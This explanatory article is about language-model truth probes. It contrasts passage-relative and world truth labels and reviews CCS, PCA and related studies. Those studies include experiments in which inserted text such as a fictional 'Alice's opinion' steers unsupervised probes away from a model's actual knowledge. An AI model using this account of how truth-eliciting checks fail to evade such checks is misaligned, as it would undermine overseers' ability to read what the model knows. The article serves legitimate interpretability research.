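# Passage-relative truth and world truth as labels for language-model truth probes

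## What it means for a statement about a passage to be true

A truth probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement in the model's input is true. Researchers build these probes because language models often give false answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones. If the activations contain information about truth that is missing from the answers, a probe may recover it, and some researchers call this information the model's "knowledge" or "beliefs". Many of the experiments use single sentences of general fact, for which "true" has only one meaning. When the input also contains a passage, "true" can mean either that the passage states something or that it is true in the world. The two can differ because a passage may be fictional or wrong.

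Take a short biography in which someone has altered one detail:

> Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist. She was born in Paris in 1867, and in 1903 she won the Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel.

A yes/no question follows the biography: "Was Marie Curie born in Paris?" "Yes" is correct as an answer about the biography but wrong as an answer about Curie, who was born in Warsaw. Whether a probe that gives "Yes" a high probability passes or fails therefore depends on the experimenter's answer key, and the wording of the question doesn't specify which key to use.

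### How a truth probe works

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called an activation. Probing studies usually take the vector at the last token because, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, the last position in this kind of model has access to every token before it. Those tokens include any passage that precedes the question. When a question about Curie follows the altered biography, the vector at the end of the question may carry information about Curie from training as well as from the text the model has just processed.

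A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(h) = σ(θ · h)

Here h is the activation minus the average activation, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight vector θ is the truth direction. It is perpendicular to the flat boundary, where p equals 0.5, between the statements the probe classes as true and those it classes as false. The simplest way to find θ is to subtract the average activation for known false statements from the average for known true ones. Logistic regression, another common method, fits θ to the same labels. Both methods need labeled training statements, so someone has to decide what "true" means before the probe is trained.

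Bao and colleagues tested whether the probe could produce the direction by itself. They trained four types of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with randomly reset weights, using statements about classes of animals. On held-out statements, the probes reached an AUROC (the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one) between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.50 is guessing. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0, so the direction comes from something the model learned. But no passage preceded these statements, so the result doesn't show what the same direction would track after an altered biography.

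Some methods do without labels and use contrast pairs instead. A contrast pair is the same question completed with two opposite answers, such as "Yes" and "No". Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a θ that minimises, on average over many pairs, the quantity

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations for the two answers. The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the right-hand term keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. For the Curie question, a probe that tracks the biography would give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". A probe that tracks the facts would give 0 and 1. Both score a perfect zero on this objective, which therefore cannot by itself prefer one to the other.

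### Two labels, and when one is missing

The passage label of a statement is true if the supplied text states or implies the statement, and false if the text contradicts it. The world label is true if the statement is actually true, regardless of the text. A conflict item is an input for which the two labels are opposite. Bao and colleagues make a related distinction among earlier probing studies. They write that most concern truth grounded in "parametric knowledge", meaning information stored in the model's weights, while others concern truth grounded in the context.

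| Statement | Passage label | World label | Type of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903 | true | true | labels agree |
| Curie was born in Vienna | false | false | labels agree |
| Curie was born in Paris | true | false | conflict item |
| Curie was born in Warsaw | false | true | conflict item |
| Curie had two daughters | none | true | passage silent |
| The lighthouse keeper owned a dog (in a story that invents him and gives him one) | true | none | subject invented |

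The last two rows need care because dataset builders often have to fill the empty cell. The biography does not mention Curie's children. If an experimenter enters "false" for every statement the passage doesn't support, the statement about her two daughters becomes a conflict item, even though the passage doesn't contradict it.

Philosophers disagree over whether a plain statement about a person who never existed is false or has no truth value. Suppose half the passages in a test set are invented stories, and half the statements about each story have a true passage label. If the experimenter labels statements about invented people as false of the world, the passage and world labels conflict on a quarter of the test. A probe that tracks the passages perfectly then loses 25 points of "world" accuracy without getting any fact about the world wrong. Leaving the world label blank for these statements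 avoids this. For a historical novel, the experimenter has to sort the statements one by one, because some of its people existed.

### Stated, implied and true

The biography states that Curie was born in Paris. It implies that she was born in France only when combined with a fact that isn't in the text, that Paris is in France. Likewise, it contradicts "Curie was born in Warsaw" only when combined with the fact that a person has one birthplace. So the passage label depends on general knowledge, even though it sets aside the one fact that the alteration changed. *The Great Beetle Debate*, a philosophical paper on names in fiction, makes the general point that a fiction can "say" something even if the text contains neither a sentence stating it nor any sentence that logically entails it.

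It is not always clear how much outside knowledge to use when labeling a statement as true or false of a passage. Many readers of the altered biography would infer that Curie's first language was French, but others would assume that her family was still Polish and had moved. Changing one detail makes some related statements ambiguous in this way. Passage labels are much clearer for questions closely tied to the altered detail than for more distant ones.

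In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) treated much talk about fiction as containing an operator, "in such-and-such fiction", which speakers often leave out. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true with the operator and not true without it. On his analysis, a statement is true in a fiction if it holds in the possible worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact and which otherwise differ as little as possible from ours. This explains why a story can imply truths it doesn't state, such as that Paris is in France, when it gives no reason to think otherwise. Lewis also offered a second version, which compares those worlds with what the community that produced the fiction believed the world was like, instead of with our world. The two versions can give different answers where that community was mistaken. If "passage" replaces "fiction", the passage label is a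 statement's truth value with the operator, and the world label is its truth value without it.

Five years later, Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, warned that what is true in an author's fiction might not be true of the world, because the author may be mistaken or want to deceive. He also discussed texts that contradict themselves, such as the Holmes stories, where Dr Watson's only wound is in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. Lewis had earlier suggested counting as true only what holds in every consistent fragment of the stories, so neither location would count. He came to prefer counting each location as true in the stories, but not both together. Careless editing can cause the same problem in an experiment. If an edit moves Curie's birth to Paris but leaves "the Warsaw-born physicist" further down in the biography, neither city has a clean passage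 label.

News reports add a complication because one text can contain claims from several people. *FactBank 1.0* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) contains 208 newswire and broadcast news documents in which annotators marked how factual each event was according to a given source. In an example from *From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008), the newspaper Izvestiya said that the leaders of the G-7 countries pretended everything was fine in Russia's economy. That everything was fine is a fact according to the leaders and false according to Izvestiya, while the writer of the sentence takes no position. The scheme also has values for degrees of certainty, from "certainly" through "probably" to "possibly", and for a source that does not know or does not commit itself, but no value that records whether the event took place.

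A statement can therefore have a single passage label only relative to one voice, normally the author's or narrator's. If the biography read "a neighbour said that Curie was born in Paris", the statement that she was born in Paris would be true according to the neighbour, but the author would have left the matter open. The FactBank annotators had explicit tests for choosing between factuality values and still did not always agree. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When Saurí and Pustejovsky examined disagreements in a tenth of the corpus, about two thirds came from ambiguous sentences, often because readers could not tell how much of the sentence "he said" covered. So on ordinary prose, some of a probe's apparent errors against the passage label will be defects in the label.

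### What accuracy can and cannot reveal

Suppose every item in a test has both labels and a share c of the items are conflict items. A probe that always follows the passage scores 100% on passage labels and 1 − c on world labels. A probe that always follows the world has the same two scores the other way round. With 1,000 items of which 50 conflict, the figures are these:

| Probe | Passage labels, all 1,000 | World labels, all 1,000 | Passage labels, 50 conflict items | World labels, 50 conflict items |
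|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the passage | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Always follows the world | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Two opposite probes differ by five points on the whole test, and ordinary errors can completely hide a gap of that size. For example, a probe that follows the world and is right on 90% of items of every type has a world accuracy of 90%, but so does a probe that follows the passage on all 50 conflict items and is right on 94.7% of the rest. On the conflict items alone, the first probe's world accuracy is 90% and the second's is zero.

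A little algebra gets the hidden quantity back out of published totals. Let a be a probe's accuracy on the items where the labels agree, and let b be the share of conflict items on which it matches the passage label. Then

passage accuracy = (1 − c)a + cb

world accuracy = (1 − c)a + c(1 − b)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes a and leaves a difference of c(2b − 1), so that

b = ½ + (passage accuracy − world accuracy) / 2c

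If the test with 50 conflict items gives 93% accuracy on passage labels and 90% on world labels, b is 0.8, which means the probe's output matches the passage label on four out of five conflict items. Readers can't calculate b if a paper omits c or either accuracy.

On conflict items, passage accuracy and world accuracy always sum to one, because the two labels are opposite and each prediction must match exactly one of them. A probe with 30% world accuracy on these items therefore has 70% passage accuracy, so it tracks the passage label fairly well even though its world accuracy is below chance. A score near 50% is harder to interpret. The probe may be guessing, or it may follow the passage on some kinds of item and the world on others, and both can produce the same average. With 50 conflict items, a score near 50% also has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way.

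The choice of conflict items can also make results misleading. Experimenters often insert a falsehood into the passage and test only that statement, so every conflict item is true according to the passage and false in the world. A probe that classed every statement as true would then appear to track the passage perfectly. If the passage says Curie was born in Paris, testing both "Curie was born in Paris" and "Curie was born in Warsaw" would reveal the problem, because the probe would match the passage label on only the first.

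### Prior, conditional and marginal belief

The two labels describe statements, but a probe reads a model, which may give the passage more or less weight. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) separate three quantities that a probe might be measuring. The prior belief is the probability the model gives a statement without the passage. The conditional belief is the probability it gives the statement when it assumes the passage is true. The marginal belief is the probability it gives when it uses its own estimate of whether the passage is true.

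Their example has a premise Q, "December is during the winter for New York", and a hypothesis H, "In New York, days are shortest in December". Some made-up numbers show how far the quantities can diverge. Let the model give Q a probability of 0.98, let it give H a probability of 0.99 if Q is true, and 0.05 if Q is false. Its marginal belief in H weighs both possibilities:

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.97

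If the text denies Q, the conditional belief, which assumes the denial is true, drops to 0.05. The marginal belief stays at 0.97 because the model's own estimate of Q has not changed. If the text affirmed Q instead, the conditional belief would be 0.99 and the marginal belief would still be 0.97. When the text denies Q, H is a conflict item because its passage label is false, given ordinary knowledge about seasons, and its world label is true. The conditional belief agrees with the passage label, and the marginal belief agrees with the world label.

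Prior and marginal belief are harder to tell apart. For a perfectly coherent model they are the same number, since the sum above is the law of total probability applied to H. Schouten and colleagues leave the sum unsimplified to stress that marginal belief depends on how the model relates Q to H. In an actual model the two could differ. For example, the model might give H a probability of 0.8 when H stands alone and 0.97 once the text has mentioned winter, whether the text affirms or denies that December is a winter month. Affirming and denying the premise have the same effect under marginal belief, while the text has no effect under prior belief. Schouten and colleagues' experiments make comparisons of this sort by placing affirmed and denied premises before a hypothesis.

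They also allow for beliefs between the conditional and the marginal, where a model partly trusts the text. If the denial lowered the model's estimate of Q from 0.98 to 0.5, its belief in H would be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.52. The probe's output for H would change from true to false once the estimate of Q fell below about 0.48. By Bayes' rule, the estimate would fall that far from 0.98 only if the model treated the denial as roughly 53 times as likely to appear if Q were false as if Q were true. That is a lot of trust to place in one sentence about the seasons, but perhaps not in a reference work on an obscure subject.

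The test is much less informative when the subject is obscure. If the altered biography is about a minor chemist who was absent from the training data, a model that weighs the text sensibly will move most of the way to the stated birthplace, and its output will look much like that of a model that always follows the text. An answer that is wrong by the world label might then come from following the passage or from ignorance. To separate the two, an experimenter has to ask each question without the passage first and keep only the conflict items that the model answers correctly.

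## Unsupervised probes on reading questions and on reviews with an inserted opinion

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to avoid relying on labels, because people make mistakes and future models may answer questions that people cannot check. Without labels, however, nothing specifies whether "true" means true according to the passage or true in the world. Their models date from 2019 to 2021 and are small by current standards, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but the argument about the loss (the quantity that training minimises) applies to a model of any size.

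### The two terms of the loss

Burns and colleagues record the activation at the last token for each answer in a contrast pair. The two activations differ a great deal just because the texts end in different words. To remove this difference, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same separately for "No". They then train a linear probe to minimise the objective given earlier, which adds a consistency term, [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]², to a confidence term, min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}². The confidence term is not enough on its own, because it is also zero when the probe gives both answers a probability of 0. Both terms are zero only when one answer gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0.

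The confidence term also limits what the probe's output can mean. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its loss by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead, regardless of how sure the model is. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1. If a model only half trusts a passage, a CCS probe can at best show which way the model leans.

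After training, the probe sorts the questions into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is "Yes". A probe that gives 1 to every true answer and 0 to every false one has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the answer key and reported the better one, so test accuracy could never be below 50%. They also suggested a way to identify the "false" group without labels, which is to join two statements from opposite groups with "and". One of the two must be false, so the joined statement is false, and the group the probe puts it in is the "false" group.

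When the passage and world labels disagree on every test item, the mirror image of a probe that tracks passage truth tracks world truth. If an experimenter keeps whichever version has the higher world accuracy, a probe that matches the passage labels perfectly will score 100% on world labels. The experimenter therefore has to choose the version on items where the two labels agree. Joining statements with "and" doesn't help to choose between the labels, because a joined statement with one false part is false by either standard.

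### What fixes the answers in the ten datasets

Burns and colleagues illustrate the problem with questions such as "Are cats mammals?", but none of their ten datasets consists of standalone general-knowledge questions. In nine of them, the model reads some text before it answers, and the question is often about that text.

| Dataset | Question | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, Amazon | Is this review positive or negative? | the supplied review |
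| AG News | Which of two topics does this news text have? | the supplied text |
| DBpedia | Which of two categories fits this description? | the supplied text, and normally also the world, because the thing described exists |
| RTE | Does this text imply this hypothesis? | the supplied text, read with general knowledge |
| QNLI | Does this paragraph answer this question? | the supplied text |
| COPA | Which event is the likelier cause or effect of this one? | general knowledge, applied to a supplied premise |
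| Story Cloze | Which ending suits this short story? | general knowledge, applied to a supplied story |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question about a fact, with a passage from Wikipedia | the supplied passage, and nearly always also the world |
| PIQA | Which of two solutions works for this everyday task? | the world |

"The sentiment of this review is positive" is a statement about the review, so its truth depends only on the review, not on the quality of the film. The passage and the world therefore cannot conflict here as they do in the altered biography of Marie Curie. They can conflict in RTE, because a text may imply a hypothesis that is false in the world, but the question is explicitly about what the text implies.

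Averaged over the ten datasets and five of the models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. These averages omit a sixth model, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the datasets. Most of the datasets concern a supplied text, so the CCS figure mostly measures how well CCS finds correct answers about such texts.

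CCS also transferred between tasks: a probe trained only on Amazon reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% across the datasets. Burns and colleagues took this kind of transfer as a sign that models may have a task-independent representation of truth, but a representation of "the correct answer to this question" would transfer just as well. That representation would match the text in RTE and the world in PIQA, and it is unclear which it would match when a factual question follows a false passage.

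In one experiment, Burns and colleagues did add false text by placing a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The questions that followed were unrelated to the absurd answers, so the added text created no conflict items, and the result doesn't show whether CCS keeps to the facts when the text is wrong. Burns and colleagues also found that correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the drop in UnifiedQA's accuracy may have come from the unusual format of the input.

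### How BoolQ got its answers

BoolQ is the dataset closest to the Curie example, because its questions are about facts and come with a passage. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) started with anonymised Google searches that opened with a word such as "did", "is" or "can", and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the first five results. Before seeing the page, an annotator decided whether the question was clear and asked for factual information. If so, the annotator looked for a passage on the page with enough information to answer it, and marked the answer "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 of the resulting questions, which numbered about 16,000, with equal numbers of each answer.

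These are passage labels, because the annotators took the answers from the passages. But the people who typed the questions into Google wanted to know about the world, and nobody altered the Wikipedia text. The passage label and the world label can differ when Wikipedia is mistaken or out of date. For instance, a passage supports the answer "no" to "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" by describing their defeat in the 2016 final, and a later win would make this a conflict item. Questions about fiction, such as whether the Incredible Hulk is one of the Avengers, have a passage label but no plain world label. They made up 4% of the 200 questions that one of the researchers sorted by topic.

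Burns and colleagues tested on 400 BoolQ questions, 40% of their sample. If 1% of these are conflict items, only four questions can distinguish a probe that follows the passage from one that follows the world. The answer key also contains mistakes. Clark and colleagues checked 110 answers and disagreed with 11, of which six were debatable and five came from an annotator misreading the passage. At that rate, about 5% of all the answers would be misreadings, and they would probably outnumber the conflict items.

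Clark and colleagues also estimated that 38.7% of the questions need only a paraphrase of the passage and that 8.5% need a fact from elsewhere. For example, one passage says that the series *Designated Survivor* was filmed in Toronto, and a reader has to know that the White House isn't in Toronto to conclude that it wasn't filmed at the White House. For another 6.6%, readers have to infer the answer from what the passage leaves out. One passage says that the speed skater Bonnie Blair's daughter competed at the 2018 Olympic trials, and the annotator inferred that she didn't make the team, since the passage would have mentioned it if she had.

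Clark and colleagues found that models given only the question, without the passage, did very poorly. A current model would probably do much better, partly because developers usually include Wikipedia in the training data. This is even clearer for UnifiedQA, whose developers trained it on BoolQ itself. If a model learned its facts from the encyclopedia the passages come from, its prior beliefs will nearly always agree with the passages, so we cannot tell from high accuracy on BoolQ whether the probe is reading the model's prior belief or what the passage says.

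### Conflict items and the loss

Conflict items are easy to make from BoolQ. Suppose an experimenter edits one passage to say that the crew of *Designated Survivor* filmed in the White House. The experimenter edits another to say that the Pro Football Hall of Fame never admitted Tim Brown, who in fact entered it in 2015. A third passage, on Michigan's three nuclear power plants, is left unchanged. The table gives the probabilities that two perfect probes would assign to "Yes" and "No".

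| Question | Passage label of "Yes" | World label of "Yes" | Probe that follows the passage | Probe that follows the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was *Designated Survivor* filmed in the White House? | true | false | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame? | false | true | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Are there any nuclear power plants in Michigan? | true | true | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

For the question about *Designated Survivor*, the probe that follows the passage has a consistency term of [1 − 1 − 0]² = 0 and a confidence term of min{1, 0}² = 0. For the probe that follows the world, the terms are [1 − 0 − 1]² = 0 and min{0, 1}² = 0. Both terms are also zero in the other two rows, so both probes have a total loss of zero. So does a probe that follows the passage about the series and the world about Tim Brown. All eight ways of answering the three yes/no questions have a loss of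 zero.

The loss can favour the world label when a passage doesn't contain the answer. If the passage about Tim Brown doesn't mention the Hall of Fame, neither "Yes" nor "No" is true according to the passage. A probe that gives both answers a probability of 0 has a consistency term of 1, and a probe that gives both 0.5 has a confidence term of 0.25. A probe that follows world truth still has a loss of zero. But the BoolQ annotators chose passages that contained the answer. Even in a dataset where many passages didn't, a probe could have zero loss by following the passage when it contains the answer and world truth when it doesn't.

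Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a general version of this result. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Its two probabilities always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so its loss is zero. CCS gets its final answer by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which here gives

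½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q)

The probe's answers are therefore exactly those of the arbitrary rule.

This theorem assumes outputs of exactly 0 and 1, which a sigmoid can approach but never reach. In another theorem, Farquhar and colleagues drop that assumption and show how to change any probe's answers without changing its loss. To change the answer to a question, they subtract each of its two probabilities from 1. A pair of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards a probability near 0 but not one near 1. The theorem therefore uses a corrected confidence term, which rewards both equally and stays at 0.01.

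Neither theorem requires the probe to be linear or determines which probe training will find. A linear probe can give h(q) for one answer and 1 − h(q) for the other only if the activations contain information about whether the answer matches the rule. Representing whether an answer matches the passage or the facts helps a model predict text, whereas representing whether it matches most arbitrary rules, in a form that carries over to new questions, would not. The loss does not distinguish between matching the passage and matching the facts, so which one the probe learns depends on which is easier to find in the activations.

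Levinstein and Herrmann showed that a probe can learn something unrelated to either label. They trained CCS on the activations of LLaMA 30b, using pairs of simple factual sentences and their negations. The loss was close to zero, but the accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, one probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, although only about half of each kind were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this.

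### Reviews with an inserted opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when the text contains a competing feature. They used the IMDb, BoolQ and DBpedia datasets and three models: T5-11B, Chinchilla-70B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. Besides CCS, they tried two standard methods on the difference between the two activations in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

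The simplest test adds the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. A more realistic version introduces an expert named Alice and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." A film review follows, then either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt ends with "What do you think? I think it is" and one of the two answers. The results for Chinchilla on IMDb were as follows.

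| Added text | Accuracy on the review's sentiment | Accuracy on the added feature |
|---|---|---|
| none | high for all three methods | not applicable |
| "Banana" or "Shed" | 50% | high for PCA and k-means; 100% in many CCS runs but not in others |
| Alice's opinion | low for all three methods | high for all three methods |

Alice's opinion is random, so it matches the review's sentiment about half the time, and a probe that follows her perfectly will score about 50% on sentiment, which is chance. Subtracting the averages does not remove her influence, because "positive" agrees with her on half the prompts and disagrees on the other half, which cancels out in the average. The activations still contained information about the review. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted them, they saw two main groups that corresponded to Alice's opinion, each with smaller groups for the sentiment. Logistic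 regression with labels also recovered the sentiment, although they measured its accuracy on its own training data, which inflates the result.

The pattern was similar on BoolQ and DBpedia. A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this pattern in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but for T5-FLAN-XXL the prompt had to repeat the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that training to follow instructions made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust. Probing a different layer of Chinchilla did not solve the problem.

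Another experiment replaces Alice's opinion of the text with examples of her sorting DBpedia descriptions into topics. She dislikes capitalism, so she deliberately gives the wrong topic whenever a description is about a company. The prompt then presents a new description and ends with "Alice says" and one of two choices. Half of the new descriptions were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to choose between each probe and its mirror image, so a probe that followed Alice would be scored as wrong on companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate throughout, and the probes on T5-11B had mostly learned whether a text was about a company.

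### Whose claim the probes followed

Both labels in the IMDb experiment depend only on the prompt. One is whether the supplied review is positive, and the other is Alice's opinion, which is part of the same text. In the BoolQ version, the original answer is normally correct according to both the passage and the world, so a probe that follows Alice's opinion departs from both. The experiments show that a claim attributed to one person in a text can determine the probe's output, even when the rest of the text supports the opposite. Because neither experiment sets the passage against the facts, they do not show which of the two an unsupervised probe's output would match in a conflict.

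For the choice between passage and world labels, it also matters that part of the switch to Alice's answers may be a correct reading of odd prompts. If everyone copies Alice's answers, the speaker of "I think it is positive" presumably does too, so the prompt implies that this sentence is true whenever Alice thinks the review is positive. In the company experiment, the prompt includes an explanation that Alice will give the wrong topic, and the statement to assess begins with "Alice says". In both cases, following Alice is correct by the passage label of the complete statement. It is still a failure for the purpose of Farquhar and colleagues, who were asking whether the methods find the model's own knowledge.

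Farquhar and colleagues mention an even simpler explanation. When the answer matches Alice's opinion, the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, and the probe may detect only this repetition. The company experiment avoids this problem because Alice gives no answer for the new text. But its effect appeared only with CCS, on one model and in about half of the runs. The evidence that probes can detect what a character thinks is therefore much weaker than the evidence that an inserted sentence can change what they detect.

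CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the consistency term does little, because PCA doesn't use it. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) gives a reason to qualify this. Let a and b be the positions of the two answers' activations along some direction. PCA looks for the direction with the largest value of

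Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

The variances are large for any prominent feature. The covariance term adds to the total when the two answers move in opposite directions, which is close to what the consistency term requires. The covariance term also matches the objective of a variant of CCS from Schouten and colleagues. PCA on contrast pairs therefore favors consistency as well as prominence, so its agreement with CCS is weaker evidence that consistency is irrelevant. Alice's opinion is both prominent and consistent, since an answer that agrees with her is always paired with one that disagrees.

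### Better prompts, normalisation, constraints and labels

Defenders of unsupervised probes can reply that the experiments used artificial prompts and an early version of the method. They could tell the model which kind of truth they want, remove distracting features before training, require more than two probabilities to be consistent with each other, or add a few labels. Researchers have since tried several of these changes.

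Farquhar and colleagues tested different prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Instructions to take each question literally and "as a question about the real world" improved accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means, but had a less consistent effect on the other models. They count this against the methods, because a probe that found the model's knowledge should not need such instructions. But an instruction about the real world is relevant when the aim is to get the world label. The result gives some hope that wording can steer a probe towards one label.

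Later results are less encouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, which were unrelated. Most methods picked out political leaning even when the prompt was written to elicit accuracy, because political leaning was the more prominent feature in the model, Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the prompt's wording may therefore fail to bring out the world label if the passage label is more prominent.

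The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) has the same weakness, although it does not train a probe. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable and logically consistent. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than random guessing. The model did not already connect quality with the sun, so searching for consistent labels could not recover that criterion.

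In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito and colleagues (2024) changed the normalisation by grouping similar contrast pairs and then subtracting each group's averages. If the groups separate reviews Alice thinks are positive from those she thinks are negative, her opinion is the same throughout each group, and subtracting the averages removes it. The review's sentiment still varies within the group, so the probe can find it.

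It's less clear how subtracting a group's average could remove a passage label. Suppose the groups separate altered passages from unaltered ones. The two labels agree on the unaltered passages and are exact opposites on the altered ones, so both still vary within every group. The two probes divide each group in the same way and differ only in which side of the altered group they label true, which subtracting an average cannot determine.

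Added constraints would require probabilities to be consistent across many related statements. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to fail because a capable model can represent other people's beliefs, which are often as consistent as its own. Burns suggested in 2022 that few features in a model would look like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because internet text reflects the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and individuals, and a model that represents them all will predict that text better.

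Levinstein and Herrmann argue more generally that coherence cannot single out truth. Let P(x) mean that x has some property, such as being commonly believed. For any such property,

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

so a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" can satisfy a requirement that probabilities sum to one. Their example isn't perfect, because the part after the plus sign is the negation of the whole phrase, whereas a contrast pair negates only x. If x is true but not commonly believed, neither x nor its opposite is "true and commonly believed", and a probe that applied this property directly to both answers would give them a total of 0. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that further rules of probability would exclude some properties, but they think that many would remain.

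No set of coherence rules can exclude a probe that reads conditional belief, which takes the passage as true. A conditional probability obeys every rule that an ordinary probability does, as long as the model gives the passage some chance of being true. If the altered biography is correct, Curie was born in Paris, was therefore born in France, and was not born in Warsaw. These beliefs are as consistent with each other as the true ones are, and a researcher could check thousands of related statements without finding an inconsistency.

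If the only candidates are a perfect passage probe and a perfect world probe, a single labeled conflict item is enough to choose between them, and an experimenter who has altered a passage knows both its passage label and its world label. But a choice made on easy examples may not carry over to questions that people can't answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training a probe on labeled comparisons of numbers and applying it to school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. In some of the tests, a character in the prompt agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

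This comes closer to a conflict between text and world than the reviews do, because arithmetic decides which solution is correct and nothing in the prompt can change it. All the existing unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods tested did significantly worse on data with such problems than on ordinary data. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or mixing unsupervised training with labels from the easy task, helped only partly. However, the number comparisons contained no character who could be wrong, so their labels did not train the probe to ignore one. The experiment does not show whether training on easy conflict items would work better.

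## Probes on statements that follow an asserted or denied premise

Schouten and colleagues tested conflicts between a text and the facts more directly than the experiments with Alice's opinion did. They put a premise, often a true fact, before a hypothesis. They called the premise "correct" in one prompt and "incorrect" in another, and measured how much a truth probe's output for the hypothesis changed.

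They tested four models: Llama 2 with 7 and with 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B with and without further training to follow instructions. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the effect sizes may differ in newer models.

### Two datasets and five conditions

The main dataset is EntailmentBank, which Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. It contains 1,840 school science questions and their correct answers. For each question, trained annotators set out the facts that entail the answer. The example about the shortest days in New York comes from this dataset, which adds the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere.

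Schouten and colleagues' prompt gives the question with two options, then a line for each premise, such as 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York." is correct.' The last line is the hypothesis that answering with one of the options is correct. Changing this final "correct" to "incorrect" produces the other half of the contrast pair. EntailmentBank has no contradicted hypotheses, so Schouten and colleagues created some by combining the premises with the wrong answer, which is June in this example.

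The other dataset, SNLI, is about photographs. According to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), workers saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. They wrote one description that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The prompt introduces a picture A next to an unrelated picture B, calls a caption of A correct or incorrect, and ends with a statement about A.

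Each hypothesis appears in five conditions. The examples come from a question about why fog reduces visibility.

| Condition | Probe's output | Example of a premise |
|---|---|---|
| No premise | p(h) | none |
| Affirmed | p(h; q⁺) | "Fog is made of water droplets." is correct |
| Denied | p(h; q⁻) | "Fog is made of water droplets." is incorrect |
| Scrambled | p(h; q̃) | "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk." |
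| Unrelated | p(h; q′) | "Clouds / dusts block visible light." |

For SNLI, the unrelated premise is the caption of another photo. The prompt applies this caption to picture B, so it should be irrelevant to a statement about picture A.

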